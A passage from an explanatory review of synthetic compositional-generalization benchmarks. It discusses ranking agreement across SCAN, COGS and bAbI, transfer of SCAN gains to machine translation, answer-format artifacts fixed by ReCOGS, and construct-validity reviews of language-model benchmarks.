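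Individual τ values deserve little weight, because six approaches make only 15 pairs. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes τ by 0.13, compared with about 0.01 for the 20 approaches of Liu and colleagues. Two unrelated rankings of six approaches will reach a τ of 0.7 or higher nearly 3 per cent of the time, so 153 comparisons could produce about four such values by chance. The averages are more reliable, but they all depend on the same six approaches, and a different six could change them all.

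Results also varied between training runs. Repeating the same test with a different random starting point gave an average τ of only 0.76, so two different tests could hardly agree more closely. The variation was extreme on SCAN's "turn left" split, where four of the six approaches averaged between 61 and 70 per cent but had standard deviations of 11 to 19 points across runs, so their order is mostly luck. On another SCAN split, five of the six scored about 1 per cent or less. Two of the ten high values pair this split with Spider and depend partly on differences between those very low scores.

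Sun and colleagues checked whether very easy or very hard tests had distorted the results. The correlation between a pair's average score and its concurrence was 0.026, and they concluded there was no such effect. This correlation would miss the effect if both extremes lowered concurrence, but they also saw no pattern in the plotted data.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the words in three of the datasets with invented strings. The pretrained models' scores fell sharply, while the other models' scores did not. The τ between the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and COGS, and below 0.3 for SCAN. Pretrained models had evidently benefited from knowing the words, although invented strings may also be harder for them to process. Either way, changing the words can alter the ranking even when the rules of composition stay the same.

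These results are good evidence that a score on one compositional test is a poor predictor of scores on another. They are weaker evidence about specialized systems designed to do well on SCAN, which Sun and colleagues left out because they were too narrow to run on every dataset. Including those systems would probably have lowered SCAN's agreement with the other datasets.

### From SCAN to machine translation

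While concurrence compares existing methods, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, changed one network to do better on SCAN, then tested whether the changes also helped with translation. They started with the convolutional network that had done fairly well on SCAN's "jump" split and focused on two of its features: the restriction to nearby words and the gates that control how much of each layer's result is passed on.

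They gave a Transformer a similar gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the output of each attention layer. Then they tried three ways of making it favour nearby words. One replaced attention with convolutions, another blocked attention beyond a fixed distance, and the third, borrowed from T5, let the network learn how much to favour each distance. The table shows percentage accuracy on the jump split and translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

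| Network | SCAN, jump | German to English | Nepali to English | English to Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.4 | 34.64 | 7.94 | 4.43 |
| Gate only | 17.2 | 34.28 | 7.58 | 4.36 |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7 | 33.44 | 7.59 | 4.63 |
| Gate and fixed distance | 33.6 | 34.32 | 7.44 | 4.12 |
| Gate and learned distances | 43.0 | 34.66 | 8.40 | 5.01 |

All four changes helped on SCAN, but none produced a real gain in German-to-English translation, where there was plenty of training data. Three made the translations slightly worse. The network with learned distances improved on the ordinary Transformer for Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less data. Chaabouni and colleagues report relative gains of 3.6 to 13.1 per cent in the four translation directions, which amount to 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points because the original scores were so low.

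They also built a translation test that resembles the jump split. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, "response" appeared with only one adjective, "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test sentences paired it with adjectives such as "new", which comes first. The ordinary Transformer produced the right noun and adjective in 64 per cent of the test sentences, and the network with learned distances did so in 73 per cent. The other variants scored between 67 and 70, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

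Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the generalization SCAN tests is useful when data are scarce or the test differs from the training set. The French result supports this quite well, because the task is similar to SCAN's and uses real sentences. The Nepali and Sinhala results are more ambiguous, because a preference for nearby words might help a network learn from little data for reasons unrelated to compositional generalization. The fixed-distance network also did worse than the ordinary Transformer in all four translation directions for these languages, despite scoring ten times as high on SCAN's jump split.

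SCAN alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which change to keep. Chaabouni and colleagues chose the network with learned distances for their main experiments because it was the only one of the four that had not become worse at translating German, though it also had the best SCAN score.

### When the answer format causes the failure

A synthetic test can also make models look worse than they are. One example is COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020. Its test of new combinations includes familiar words in new grammatical roles and sentences with more nested clauses than any in training. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the Transformer scored 99.5 per cent on ordinary COGS sentences but 56.1 per cent on the new combinations, where the two LSTMs scored 21 and 15 per cent.

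The difficulty came partly from how COGS writes its answers. In the correct formula for "Mila liked that the cake was offered to Emma", the cake is x₄, the liking is x₁ and the offering is x₆. These numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero, and any consistent renumbering would describe the same situation. But the scoring requires an exact match, so a model that parsed the sentence correctly but called the cake x₂ throughout would get no credit.

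The numbers are also a particular problem in the new combinations. A longer sentence needs numbers that the model has rarely or never written in training. COGS's training sentences attach phrases like "on the table" only to objects, while some test sentences attach them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The phrase pushes the verb to a later position, so the model has to write an unusual number for the verb as well as work out who did what.

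In 2023, Wu, Manning and Potts showed that many of the worst results on the COGS benchmark were due to incidental details of its formulas and training sentences. When they rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and varied the positions of words in the training sentences, ordinary networks began to succeed on types of sentence where they had scored close to zero. Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, gives the objects and events arbitrary numbers and accepts any formula equivalent to the official one. ReCOGS was still hard for the models, so the original answer format had exaggerated a real weakness.

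Training settings had a large effect too. In 2021, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a Transformer's score on COGS from 35 to 81 per cent, mainly by changing how it encoded positions and training it for longer. The 35 per cent was therefore not the limit of what Transformers could do, and neither were their first scores on the Long Range Arena.

Sun and colleagues ran into a smaller version of the formatting problem. Some models put spaces in slightly different places or could not write a particular symbol, and the exact-match rule marked their answers wrong. The researchers corrected for these differences before scoring.

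### Unit tests and configurable generators

Defenders of artificial tests can reply that these tests shouldn't be expected to rank methods as SQuAD does. Kuhnle distinguishes evaluating applications, which estimates how well a system will do a real job, from evaluating capabilities, which checks for one ability. He compares capability tests to unit tests, which programmers use to check single functions. Unit tests include inputs that hardly ever occur in practice and should give a clear pass or fail, but they guarantee nothing about the whole program. Low concurrence is no objection to such a test, because scores can't correlate with anything once every competent system passes.

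This defence explains bAbI's low concurrence when models train on 9,000 examples, since nearly all the models pass. It works less well for the smaller training sets. Tamari and colleagues describe their own tasks as unit tests, where a poor score is a warning of trouble on harder, more natural text. RoBERTa's 39 per cent on bAbI's task 2, which requires two facts, would have been a false warning. RoBERTa scored 64.6 per cent on HotpotQA, which was designed to require several facts, while BiDAF++ got every question right on task 2 but scored 53.9 per cent on HotpotQA.

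The disagreement among length splits is also hard to reconcile with this defence. Roughly the same models should pass two unit tests of the same ability. If they do not, either at least one test also measures something else, or there is no single ability to measure. The second explanation seems quite likely for "handling longer inputs", which may involve different problems in SCAN and in database queries.

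Kuhnle proposes replacing the fixed dataset with a configurable generator. Researchers start by assuming that a model lacks the ability, choose settings that would reveal this, and use the results to design a narrower test. His generator, ShapeWorld, produces pictures of coloured shapes with statements about them. Earlier work had rated several visual question answering models as about equal, but ShapeWorld revealed substantial differences in how they handled particular kinds of statement, including statements about spatial relations.

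The recombined bAbI tasks are the best evidence for this approach, because new settings for the same toy world were enough to make results agree with those on SQuAD. But Tamari and colleagues did this only once, and training models on the new settings could make those tasks uninformative too.

Newly generated questions also help prevent models from relying on memorized answers. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65 per cent of the published physics questions but only 26 per cent of newly generated ones. Leaked questions may explain part of this drop, but the new questions may also have been harder or of a different kind.

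Adding new sentences would not have fixed COGS, however, because a program generates them and every new one would have followed the same numbering rule. Someone had to notice that the rule was irrelevant to the ability being tested. Likewise, if a shortcut appears under all of a generator's settings, generating more material will not remove it, and someone has to notice it.

### Reviews of construct validity

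Researchers often seem to skip this kind of checking. In 2025, Bean and colleagues published a systematic review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that many benchmarks had vague or disputed definitions of what they measured, and that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Such tests and estimates matter because rankings can be unstable, as they were on SCAN. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it does not show that synthetic ones are worse than others.

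Fodor argues more broadly that few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score predicts performance on useful tasks. He cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to their work. To support his point about Goodhart's law, he also draws a parallel with intelligence tests, where coaching raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of their performance on other tasks.

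Kuhnle's distinction answers part of this complaint, since a unit test isn't meant to predict performance in an application. But its designer still has to show that it measures the intended ability, and the shortcuts in recent theory-of-mind benchmarks suggest that even new tests often lack this evidence.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability precisely, keep unrelated demands such as output format out of the score, examine the errors and justify the claim that the test measures that ability. Much of this should be easier for designers of synthetic tests than for those of other benchmarks, because they control every item. They can vary the wording, length and answer format separately and check which of them changes the ranking. COGS's designers could easily have renumbered the formulas before publishing it, but it was three years before other researchers showed how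 much the numbering mattered.
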